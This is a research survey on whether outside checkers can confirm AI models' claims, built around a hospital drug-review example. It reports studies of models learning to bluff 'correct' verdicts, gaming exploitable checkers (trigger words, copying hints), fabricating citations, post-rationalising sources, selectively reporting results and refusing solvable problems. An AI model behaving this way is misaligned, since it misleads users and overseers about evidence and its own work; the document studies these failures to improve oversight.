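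These findings weaken the argument that an outside check does not depend on trusting the model. The argument still holds for a rule such as Solatorio's, which marks a number as verified only if it matches an official record. Training a model to earn the mark cannot get a mismatched number verified, although the model may learn to write fewer numbers. But when a checker judges meaning, training on its verdicts pushes the model towards whatever the checker wrongly accepts, even though the checker remains a separate program.

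An accuracy figure measured before training, such as the weak verifier's 82.9%, therefore doesn't show how well the checker will work on the trained model's answers. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee would fail for the same reason, since it requires new answers to resemble the ones that people labelled. If the hospital's gate uses the checker that the developer trained on, a false claim that the checker wrongly accepts passes both safeguards. A hospital that buys a commercial model may be unable to find out which checkers the developer used. It should test its gate on the trained model's own answers, with people labelling a sample, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model.

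## When training rewards claims that no checker can confirm

A drug review may claim that no trial contradicts its conclusion. One contrary trial, such as the 600-patient study that the agent left out, refutes this claim, but no search can prove it because any search may miss a trial. A developer who trains a model on a checker's verdicts still has to choose a reward for such claims. If the developer gives no reward, the model learns not to make these claims even when they are true, but any reward can be earned without looking for contrary evidence.

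Software shows this asymmetry more clearly. A counterexample, an input that makes a program fail, proves the program has a bug, but tests cannot prove a program is correct, since the next input may fail. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used the asymmetry to work out when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff.

### When a bluff earns more than an honest attempt

In their coding task, a model reads a Python function and gives one of two verdicts. "Correct" needs no justification and earns a reward of b on every function, because the checker can't distinguish a correct function from one with a bug that its tests miss. "Buggy" must come with a counterexample, and earns r if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise.

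If the program has a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Answering "buggy" is an honest attempt, which earns pr on average if the checker accepts a share p of the model's counterexamples.

Training again reinforces the answers that score above the average for their group of n. If k of the answers are bluffs and the rest are attempts, the expected average is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it from the expected reward for each kind of answer gives

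bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

The number of bluffs in the group affects the size of these quantities but not their signs. Training favours attempts whenever pr is greater than b, so honesty should survive when

pr/b > 1

With p = 0.7 and b = 0.5, r must be greater than 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, for training to favour attempting a counterexample. If r is 0.6, an attempt gets an average reward of 0.42, which is less than b, so training pushes the model towards calling the program correct even though 70% of its counterexamples would work. If r is 0.8, the average is 0.56 and training pushes the model towards attempting a counterexample.

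The condition also covers training that rewards abstaining, where "I don't know" is the answer with a guaranteed reward. It then gives the same confidence threshold as the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues proposed.

### Tests on logic, code and school mathematics

Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before reinforcement learning began and used the ratio pr/b to predict how each run would end. They tested the prediction in seven conditions, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

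Four conditions used Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem gives some facts, some rules and a goal, and the model must say whether the goal follows. A proof confirms that it does, and a complete list of everything that follows confirms that it doesn't. The researchers deliberately gave a reward of b for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, so that this verdict would correspond to "correct" in the coding task. This let them study bluffing where they could always check the truth. In two of these conditions, they first "sharpened" the model by training it with rewards only for valid certificates, which raised p.

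Two more conditions used code. Half of the functions were correct solutions to short programming problems, and the other half each had one planted error. For example, a function that should compute a + (n − 1) × d used n − 2 instead. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, it returns 7 instead of 9, so these inputs are a valid counterexample. The last condition used school mathematics problems, which the model could answer or decline.

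Honesty here means the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy, or the share of underivable goals that it calls underivable. In mathematics, it means the share of problems that the model answers. A run survived if honesty was at least 60% at the end, and collapsed if it was 20% or less. The table includes only ratios at which all runs ended the same way and, of those, gives the ones closest to the threshold.

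| Task | Starting model | p | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two-level proofs | The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | The same, sharpened | 0.77 | No collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
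| Code | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which is a good result for a formula with no fitted constants. But many of these figures come from a single run, and the gaps for code are wide. At a ratio of 1.25, the two code models' honesty fell to 0% and 7%, then recovered only to 39% and 49% by the end of training.

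The mathematics runs show that a model can also learn to say "I don't know" to problems it can solve. With a penalty of about 9.4 points for a wrong answer, the trained model said this to at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. This penalty is close to the one Kalai and colleagues attach to a 90% confidence threshold. It may suit a test, but as a training reward it can lead a model that is right 70% of the time to stop answering.

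### Why some runs recover

Honesty survived in two conditions in the table with ratios slightly below 1, because p can rise during training. A model that earns r only for valid counterexamples gets better at finding them. In the example with b = 0.5 and r = 0.6, attempts earn more than bluffs once p passes 0.83. Until then, training makes attempts rarer, which gives the model less practice. Honesty survives only if the attempts improve enough before they disappear, which is the race in the paper's title.

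To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave an honest verdict a reward of r with probability equal to the model's initial p, whether or not the certificate was valid. Both rewards had the same expected value at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement.

On the two-level Datalog task, at a ratio of 0.95, each reward was run four times. Under the checker, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Under the lottery, honesty ended at 1% or less in all four runs. The checker raised p from 0.77 to about 0.87. Nearly all of that increase came from better certificates, and very little from the model choosing easier problems.

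For three-level proofs at a ratio of 0.92, the researchers recorded a prediction before the runs finished. They gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and expected every lottery run to collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, but they ended at 20% to 47% honesty, compared with almost zero for the lottery runs. A checker can therefore make up for a reward slightly below the threshold, but not for one far below it.

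### The pull from correct programs

The simple condition covers only buggy programs. Training also makes the model more likely to call correct programs correct. Because the same parameters produce the verdict on both kinds of program, this makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct too. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated the size of this effect from the model's gradients, which show how training on one program changes the verdict on another. For honesty to rise from the first step, the ratio had to be about 2.1 for the two code models, instead of 1.

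The pull fades once the model reliably recognises correct programs, so a run with a ratio between 1 and 2.1 should fall and then recover. The researchers checked this by training the coding model only on buggy programs, at a ratio of 1.25. After ten steps it identified 92% of new buggy programs, compared with 26% when it also trained on correct ones. But by step 30 it called every correct program buggy too.

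Too high a reward for "buggy" pushes the model in the opposite direction, and it starts to call correct programs buggy. The table shows the code models' final results. Every run lasted 100 steps except Phi's at 1.25, which lasted 200.

| Ratio | Coder: buggy called buggy | Coder: correct called correct | Phi: buggy called buggy | Phi: correct called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
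| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models found most of the bugs but called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. A developer who tested them only on buggy programs would think they were the most honest models. The gradients had predicted this harm above a ratio of about 2.2, so there is almost no gap between rewards that cause an early fall in honesty and rewards that cause false alarms. Datalog had little of this problem because a valid proof of "derivable" received a reward of 1, more than the bluff did, so the model kept giving that verdict when it was correct.

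False alarms also appear in larger models. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to debug programs and rewarded only for passing tests. The models passed more tests but also learned to make more edits and to report bugs in code that was already correct. Adding a reward for small, verified edits cut the average change from 7–15 lines to 3, in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

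### Generous rewards followed by a cut

If p rises under a generous reward, the developer can later reduce that reward without restarting the bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the two-level Datalog model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised p to about 0.87. They then cut r to a level that would have given a ratio of 0.95 at the start but, with the higher p, gave 1.06. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for the next 100 steps, whereas it fell far in models trained at the lower reward throughout.

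The schedule made a bigger difference on three-level proofs. The sharpened model, which had already been through the generous phase, stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs, at a reward where none of the unsharpened model's runs stayed honest. The generous phase has its full effect only with a real checker. When the researchers ran it with the lottery instead on the two-level task, p did not rise, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering.

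They tested the schedule only on Datalog, where generous rewards did little harm. On code, the generous phase might teach the model to call correct programs buggy.

### What a bluffing model still represents

A model that calls every program correct might have lost the ability to recognise bugs. Bottman and Oblomkov tested for a similar loss in Datalog using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning to separate derivable goals from underivable ones, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Given one goal of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the models still represented the difference even though their answers no longer reflected it.

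This supports the argument that a model can hold information about its own claims that an outside checker lacks. But an overseer couldn't use the probe as it is to detect lies, because training had shifted its scores. With its original cut-off, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable goals as derivable, just as the models did. The overseer would need fresh examples with known answers to set a new cut-off.

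### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded unconfirmed claims on purpose, but ordinary checkers do so by mistake whenever they accept a wrong answer. If these mistakes are random, they may do little lasting damage. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), learning mostly just slows as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and reverses if it accepts wrong ones more often.

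Checker mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly sound solutions, and their accuracy stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they began to write code and make up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy fell to 0.6% in that case, compared with 85.6% with an error-free checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the checker makes it.

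Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5B model on programming problems, using either the original tests or a much larger set. The model earned 8.37 percentage points more reward in training with the original tests, but the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. About half of the suspect programs that the original tests rewarded were wrong, but the model was already writing such programs before training and did not write more of them during training.

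Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) got a much worse result in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Their 0.5B model had to replace a sequence of digits according to some rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each question included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

The difference may be due to how widely one trick works. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on multiplication and varied the number of questions on which the same wrong answer earned a reward. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one question, training cut this share to 2.5%, because that answer was penalised on every other question. When one wrong answer worked on every question, the share ended at about 16% on average.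 That rise could have been due to chance, but the share rose much further at a higher learning rate.

This fits both experiments. In the most persistent error Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, whereas Moya and colleagues' model could copy the hint every time. An unconfirmed "correct" resembles the hint because the same word earns a reward on every buggy program. The claim "no trial contradicts this conclusion" is similar, since an agent could add it to any drug review.

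Checkers can also fail on the reasons a model gives. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action. The checker tested whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model's score reached 0.94 while an exact measure of its reasons fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The researchers could largely predict this kind of failure before training by giving the checker constructed explanations and seeing which ones it scored higher. Developers can run a similar test before they train a model.

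### Consequences for checking and training

These results count against relying on rewards alone where the developer cannot tell which claims are true. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot tell from the training record which accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if all of them were right. The developer therefore needs some independent information about correctness. In their experiment, adjusting the training with the true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers raised accuracy to 95.2%.

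They also support training with a checker, even one that can confirm only one of two verdicts. The comparison with the lottery is the best evidence for this, because the only difference was whether the reward depended on valid evidence. But the developer has to set the reward within limits, remeasure p as the model changes, and test the model on cases where each verdict is right.

An evidence gate that works only after training avoids these incentives, but it can't confirm a verdict of "correct" either. It can mark the claim as unverified or require a narrower one. A tool receipt can confirm narrower claims such as "I ran 50 tests and none failed" or "I searched these two databases and found no contrary trial". Bottman and Oblomkov's models had to choose between two verdicts, so their experiments don't show whether rewarding such narrower claims would stop the bluffing.

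### From small models to large ones

The same comparison between pr and b applies to models of any size. If a larger model finds valid counterexamples more often, it needs a smaller reward to stay honest on the same task. But developers also give larger models harder tasks, and p may be low again when the agent has to find an obscure trial instead of a bug in a three-line function.

The other numbers are less likely to carry over. The pull from correct programs depends on how well a model separates the two kinds of program, which Bottman and Oblomkov measured only in small models. The threshold also depends on the training algorithm, and theirs omits the common step of dividing each group's scores by their spread. They calculate that adding this step would lower the threshold on the two-level Datalog task from a ratio of 1 to about 0.77, but they did not train a model with it.

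Increasing model size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with the weak verifier on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models gave better answers, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate. Leading commercial models are probably far larger. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models exceeded 32 billion parameters. None of the studies tested how a checker's errors affect the training of agents on long tasks, so a developer of such an agent would have to measure p and both kinds of wrong verdict on the agent itself.

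## How an answer can pass a check and still misstate its evidence

If the drug review passes every check the hospital runs, what we can conclude about its honesty depends on what the checks tested. They might have tested whether each cited source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, whether the agent relied on it, or whether the review left out evidence that would change its conclusion. Checking that a source exists is the easiest of these tests, and checking for omitted evidence is the hardest.

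### Existence

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested what happens when a model must cite sources but nobody looks them up. Naboulsi published the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model. The study used 900 questions about US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real works that few others cite, and the rest had no correct citation, so any source the model gave for them was invented.

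Twelve open-weight models answered questions from memory. They were four versions of each of three base models, one taken straight after pretraining and one after each of three post-training steps. On questions about rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after the last step. Most of the rise came in the first step, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

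The base models gave very few citations rather than more careful ones. One gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for its final version. A second experiment is more informative because it kept each model fixed and changed only the prompt. The table shows the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation.

| Models | Plain question | Asked for at least two citations | Change (points) |
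|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points, up from 33.5 before Naboulsi corrected for citations that a database lookup had wrongly accepted as real. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the post-trained models' rate to about 45%, so length explains only part of the effect.

When Naboulsi added three more models, the difference was still 41.5 points. But one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model. Its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, so the fall among the original base models does not occur in all base models.

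Reward hacking could explain the rise if developers reward answers that look well sourced without checking the sources. Naboulsi built a crude evaluator of this kind, which used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It scored one model's final version above its base version in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, so the evaluator was mostly rewarding answers with more citations.

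However, the study's main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise most steeply on rarely cited works, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it. Fabrication rose about as steeply on well-known works. Testing the original twelve models gave only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen models the chance was 83%, and the effect still did not appear.

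Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models are also better at following instructions. A model that obeys a request for two sources but cannot find them will invent some, even if no reward encouraged it. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training. The study also included no closed commercial models. It counted an answer as fabricated if even one citation was, so models that cited more had more chances to fail.

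If a hospital tells a model to cite two sources for every claim but never looks them up, it may get more invented references than if it hadn't asked for sources. A check that accepts any correctly formatted reference has the same effect. It is safer to accept only documents that the model's own searches returned, as Choi and colleagues did when they trained a model to find missing papers.

In a sample of 50 citations, database lookups agreed with Naboulsi's labels only 46% of the time, because they could not distinguish an invented work from one the databases did not cover. Adding an LLM judge that could search the web raised agreement to 96%, but agreement was about 72% in a later test with more fabricated citations.

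The judge also became stricter partway through the study. The share of citations it labeled fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, though the mix of citations had hardly changed. In most tests, Naboulsi found no sign that this distorted the comparisons between models or prompts. But a hospital with a fixed cut-off would have started blocking more citations without knowing why.

### Support

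Naboulsi's judge could also mark a real work as not supporting the claim, but it never did, so the study measures only invented works. Among agents that search, real sources that don't support the claim are a more common problem than invented ones. *DeepResearch Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, measured how often the cited page supported the claim. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the results ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for Claude with search.

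A support check can catch many of the remaining errors, but it tests only whether the source supports the sentence. If the journal has since retracted the trial in source 3, "relapse fell by 30%" still passes because the trial's text supports it. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that covers every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the source's reliability.

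*DEER*, a benchmark for long research reports, covers part of that last step by classifying sources such as journals and official statistics as reliable, and sources such as personal blogs as unreliable. That would catch a forum post but not a badly run trial in a good journal. People can also deliberately mislead automated fact-checkers and research agents. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that defences reduced the problem for research agents but did not eliminate it.

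Better citations don't guarantee better reasoning. *DEER* scores reports from 1 to 10 on several qualities. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote as a deep research agent instead of answering without search, its score for information integrity rose from 2.3 to 6.0, but its score for sound analysis fell from 5.7 to 5.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B showed the same pattern. An LLM judge graded the analysis, so the small falls are less certain than the large gains. A hospital that looked only at the citation scores would miss any decline in analysis.

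### Reliance

A post-rationalised citation can easily pass a support check, because the model chose the source to fit a sentence it had already written. Arguably, this does no harm. If source 3 reports a 30% fall, the hospital has good evidence for the claim, however the agent came to write it.

The citation does harm by leading the hospital to assume that the agent would have written a different figure if the trial had found one. An agent that writes from memory would have written 30% anyway and looked for another source to match. Its citations can look sound when its memory is right, but they don't protect the hospital from errors in that memory.

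To detect post-rationalisation, researchers have to change the evidence and see whether the citation changes too. Khan and Bhuyan used Wallat and colleagues' planting test. They added four words from the model's answer to a passage it had not cited, then ran the model again with the same instruction to answer only from the passages. In the Joker example, the model then cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon instead of an article about Heath Ledger.

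The number of citations that move means little without a control, since a model might have cited the altered passage anyway. In the main version of the test, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the researchers set the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt. Its answer to the original prompt did not cite the passage for that sentence.

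In another version of the test, the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. All of the answers cited this passage before the words were added, and between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited it somewhere. Without the first figure as a control, the second would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalisation.

The table shows the main test results for the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and for the three search agents trained from it with RLVR. Each figure is the share of claims whose citation moved to the altered passage.

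| Question set | Starting model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (web) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On NQ and HAGRID, the starting model's citation was unfaithful for about one claim in seven. None of the agents clearly improved on that rate, though the test could have missed an improvement of less than about seven points. The only difference too large to attribute to chance was on the web questions, where R-Search's rate of unfaithful citations was 3.0 points higher than the starting model's.

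The reward didn't depend on citations, which probably explains why training had so little effect on them. The researchers gave the agents fixed passages here, so the result may not hold when the agents do their own searching, as they did in training.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that, once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Nobody has checked a sample of the moved citations by hand to see how often this explanation fits. Either way, a few matching words were enough to move a citation away from a better source.

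### Completeness

A checker can miss claims because they have no citation. *DEER* illustrates this with a passage on solar cells. The first sentence cites a source for the claim that certain cells have exceeded 45% efficiency. Two later claims, that the gain comes from layering materials and that solar farms will need less land, depend on the same source but don't cite it.

In the reports that *DEER* examined, only 62.5% of verifiable claims had an explicit citation. Tracing the others back to earlier citations in the report raises coverage to about 91%. That figure still leaves out claims for which the report gives no source anywhere, such as the claim in the same example that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. *DEER* does not count these as verifiable and penalises them under a separate measure. A hospital that checked only the share of verifiable claims with support would therefore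 miss the unsourced hurricane claim.

Better tracing can deal with missing citations, but it cannot reveal evidence that the agent left out. Suppose again that the agent cites the 240-patient trial, in which 28 of 120 patients relapsed on the drug and 40 of 120 on a placebo. It leaves out the 600-patient trial, in which, say, 90 of 300 patients relapsed in each group. Together, the trials had 118 relapses among 420 patients on the drug and 130 among 420 on the placebo. The drug group's relapse rate is then 9% lower than the placebo group's, compared with 30% lower in the cited trial alone, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined result runs from a 26% fall to a 12% rise.

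Every sentence in the review can still pass. The first trial exists, it supports the 30%, and the agent may have relied on it. A checker that compares each claim only with that claim's source returns the same verdicts whether or not the second trial exists. To find the omission, it would have to start from the evidence and determine what the review should have said.

Longer answers aren't necessarily more balanced. Among the AI search engines that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested, Perplexity gave the longest answers to debate questions, yet over 83% of them were one-sided. More than 90% of its answers expressed high confidence.

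#### Selective reading

An agent can give a one-sided account without hiding anything it has read. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a public deep research agent the same documents in two orders, with either the supporting or the opposing evidence first. They scored each document from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). After two documents, the average score of what the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. What it read early also affected how it searched. By the fourth search, its queries differed in 64% of the paired runs.

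In 49% of runs, the first two documents differed from the full collection in their overall direction (for, against or neutral). A report based on only those two could have cited both correctly and still misstated the evidence as a whole.

Xiao and colleagues try to correct for this by giving more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to open. Suppose ten trials exist, six with a score of 1 and four with a score of −1, so the true average is 0.2. The search tool favours good news, so the agent has a 15% chance of opening any particular favourable trial first and a 2.5% chance of opening any particular unfavourable one. If it reads only one trial, the expected score is

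6 × 0.15 × 1 + 4 × 0.025 × (−1) = 0.8

The correction divides each score by the number of trials times the chance of opening that trial. A favourable result then counts as 1/(10 × 0.15), or about 0.67, and an unfavourable one as −1/(10 × 0.025), or −4. The expected value is

0.9 × 0.67 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.2

This is the true average, but any single run gives either 0.67 or −4, and −4 is outside the scale. Xiao and colleagues therefore first predict the score of every document, opened or not, from information available before the search. They then apply the correction only to the errors in these predictions and move the result part of the way back towards the average prediction. They call this method CESS. The table shows its results for the public agent after two documents.

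| Estimate | Average error | Change when the order is reversed | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.57 | 0.58 | 49% |
| Predictions alone | 0.24 | 0.00 | 33% |
| CESS | 0.23 | 0.07 | 31% |

Most of the improvement comes from the predictions, which ignore what the agent read, and the correction adds little here. On questions from medical systematic reviews, the full method reduced the average error by only 9% compared with averaging the documents read. The experiment is stronger evidence that the order of search results can change an agent's conclusion than that anyone can correct the error afterwards.

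#### Selective reporting

Agents that run their own experiments can also choose which results to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine learning research and write the papers. Both use an internal score to decide which of several attempts to write up.

The researchers took five attempts from a project, ranked from best to worst, and swapped their test results so that the attempt with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and vice versa. Both systems tended to pick attempts with strong test results even when the other results were weak.

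Test data should show how a method performs on cases that played no part in choosing it. Suppose a system tries 20 useless methods on the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Each method is right about half the time on average, but the best of the 20 will typically score about 59%. If the system's paper reports only that method, a checker that compares the 59% with the log will find a match, but the paper is still misleading because it doesn't mention the other 19.

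Both systems also sometimes tested their methods on only part of the supplied data, or on data they had made up, without saying so in their papers. The AI Scientist v2 also tended to choose easy tests. When it could see the best previous score on each test, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it could not see those scores. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately reported whichever measure of success looked better. The bias towards strong test results came from how the systems selected attempts, so it would affect the papers even if the model that wrote them described the chosen attempt accurately.

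Omissions from the published record can also distort an agent's answer. If researchers don't publish trials in which a drug made no difference, even a complete search will make the drug look more effective than it is. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI research systems could make this worse by producing new claims from the incomplete record faster than anyone can correct them. Its authors have not yet tested this prediction.

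### Tracing what the agent read

A natural response is to check the agent's work as well as its report. A log of searches and opened documents would show that the agent had read the 600-patient trial, and a log of experiments would show the 19 failed methods. Luo and colleagues tested how much this helps by asking an LLM to detect the kinds of flaws they had studied. Its accuracy rose from 51% when it saw only the final paper to 74% when it also had the logs and code, which still left about a quarter of the cases wrong.

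Tracing helps less with evidence the agent never opened. Xiao and colleagues' correction requires a fixed collection of documents and a record of how likely the agent was to open each one. They got both by replacing the public agent's search tool with their own, but a hospital whose agent searches the open web has neither. If the agent had no chance of opening some of the documents, the method can give only a range. When that is true of a fifth of the documents, the range covers 0.4 of the 2 points on the scale, even if the estimate for the rest is perfect.

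A log also can't show what the agent relied on. In the Joker example, it would record that the model had received both the Ledger article and the cartoon summary, whichever one it used. The planting test reveals more because it changes the evidence and reruns the model, but a hospital would have to repeat it for every claim it wanted to check.

An agent can also read the right document without taking account of it. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave research agents tasks in which one source offered an attractive but misleading answer, while more detailed records pointed to the correct one. Some agents still got the answer wrong after their searches had returned the decisive counterevidence, which would have made their logs look thorough.

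Honesty training could help most with what the agent has read but not reported. An agent trained to disclose evidence against its conclusion would mention the 600-patient trial without anyone having to search its log. It could also say that it had tried 20 methods. A checker could then test the disclosure against the log, which is easier than looking for omissions with no lead. The evidence so far doesn't show that current training reliably produces this habit, and rewarding only correct answers does nothing to reinforce it.

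To train for reliance, Khan and Bhuyan propose including the planting test in the reward, so that a model loses reward when its citation follows the added words. They have not tried this. A model might learn to rely on the passages it cites, or it might only learn to ignore repeated phrases at the end of a passage. Either would pass the test, so a developer would need a different test of reliance to tell which had happened.

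Some evidence suggests that models hold information that such training could use. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on one post-trained model's internal activity while the model wrote citations. Given one real and one fabricated citation from new questions, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% of the time. Question difficulty did not explain this result.

But a similar classifier, trained on ordinary true and false statements, did no better than chance on citations. So training a model to be truthful about facts may not be enough to make it honest about sources. The finding comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, and Naboulsi warns that it does not show the model knows which citations are fake.

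Even an honest agent can disclose only what it has noticed. It cannot mention a trial that its searches never returned, although it can say which databases it searched and how many results it opened. If it read the 600-patient trial but sincerely judged it irrelevant, it would see no reason to mention it. The hospital could still find the trial in the log if someone there, or another checker, asked why the review had left it out.

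## How each approach carries over to new settings

A safeguard can keep working after one kind of change and fail after another. If the hospital asks its drug-review agent to check a supplier's accounts, the subject changes. If it lets the agent run a whole analysis over several hours, the kind of task changes from single answers to long work with tools. If it starts judging the agent by how many reviews it finishes, the agent has a new incentive to claim that it has finished.

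### Checking claims in a new subject

An external check has knowledge of its subject built into it, and somebody has to replace that knowledge when the subject changes.

| Part of the check | Drug reviews | A supplier's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Types of evidence | Trial reports, registry entries, logged calculations | Filed accounts, invoices, bank records |
| Allowed values | Drug names, doses, units | Company names, currencies, reporting periods |
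| Sources to search | An index of medical papers | A register of company filings |
| Rule for support | A subgroup result does not support a claim about all patients | A forecast does not support a claim about actual profit |

Exact checks need the most rebuilding for a new setting. Gupta's evidence gate, for example, works only with the records and names of one credit card program. A claim checker that reads ordinary language seems to avoid most of this rebuilding because it can compare any claim with any text.

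Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested such checkers on 2,035 claims without further training. Of these, 448 came from SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts of papers; the abstracts supported 296 and contradicted 152. The other 1,587 came from CliniFact, which does the same for clinical research; the publications supported 562 and gave too little evidence to settle 1,025.

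For each claim, a program picked the five most relevant sentences from the source. A small entailment model and three LLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters then used those sentences to classify the claim as supported, contradicted, or not enough evidence. The main score is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts.

| Checker | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 if the entailment model must agree |
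|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 37.4% | 0.32 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 0.79 | 0.74 |

On SciFact, the entailment model judged 74% of the claims correctly, similar to the LLMs, which scored between 70% and 78%. On CliniFact, its accuracy fell to 27%, while the LLMs scored between 79% and 84%.

The fall comes largely from the rule that turns the entailment model's output into a verdict. The model gives each sentence a probability of supporting the claim, of contradicting it and of being neutral. The researchers weighted these by the sentence's relevance and added them up over the five sentences. They then calculated

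support score = S/(S + C)

where S is the total for support and C the total for contradiction. A score of at least 0.52 means "supported", and a score of 0.48 or less means "contradicted". The formula leaves out the neutral probability so that four irrelevant sentences can't outweigh one that settles the claim. But for one clinical claim, 97% of the total was neutral, and the other 3% split about 55 to 45 in favour of support. The score was 0.551, so the checker called the claim supported when the right verdict was "not enough evidence". It gave a definite verdict on 978 of the 1,025 claims that the source did not settle.

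The main cause was probably the new kind of verdict the entailment model had to give, rather than the clinical subject. The published figures imply that the model confirmed about two thirds of the supported claims in each dataset. All the SciFact claims in the test had a definite answer, as did the 166 additional SciFact claims that the researchers used to choose the rule and its cut-off. A hospital could repair the rule without retraining the model, but it would need labelled claims without a definite answer to set a new cut-off.

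Adding a checker that has carried over badly can make a good checker's verdicts less accurate. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues expected fewer errors if a definite verdict required the entailment model and an LLM to agree. For Qwen3, however, this rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overturned 133 right ones.

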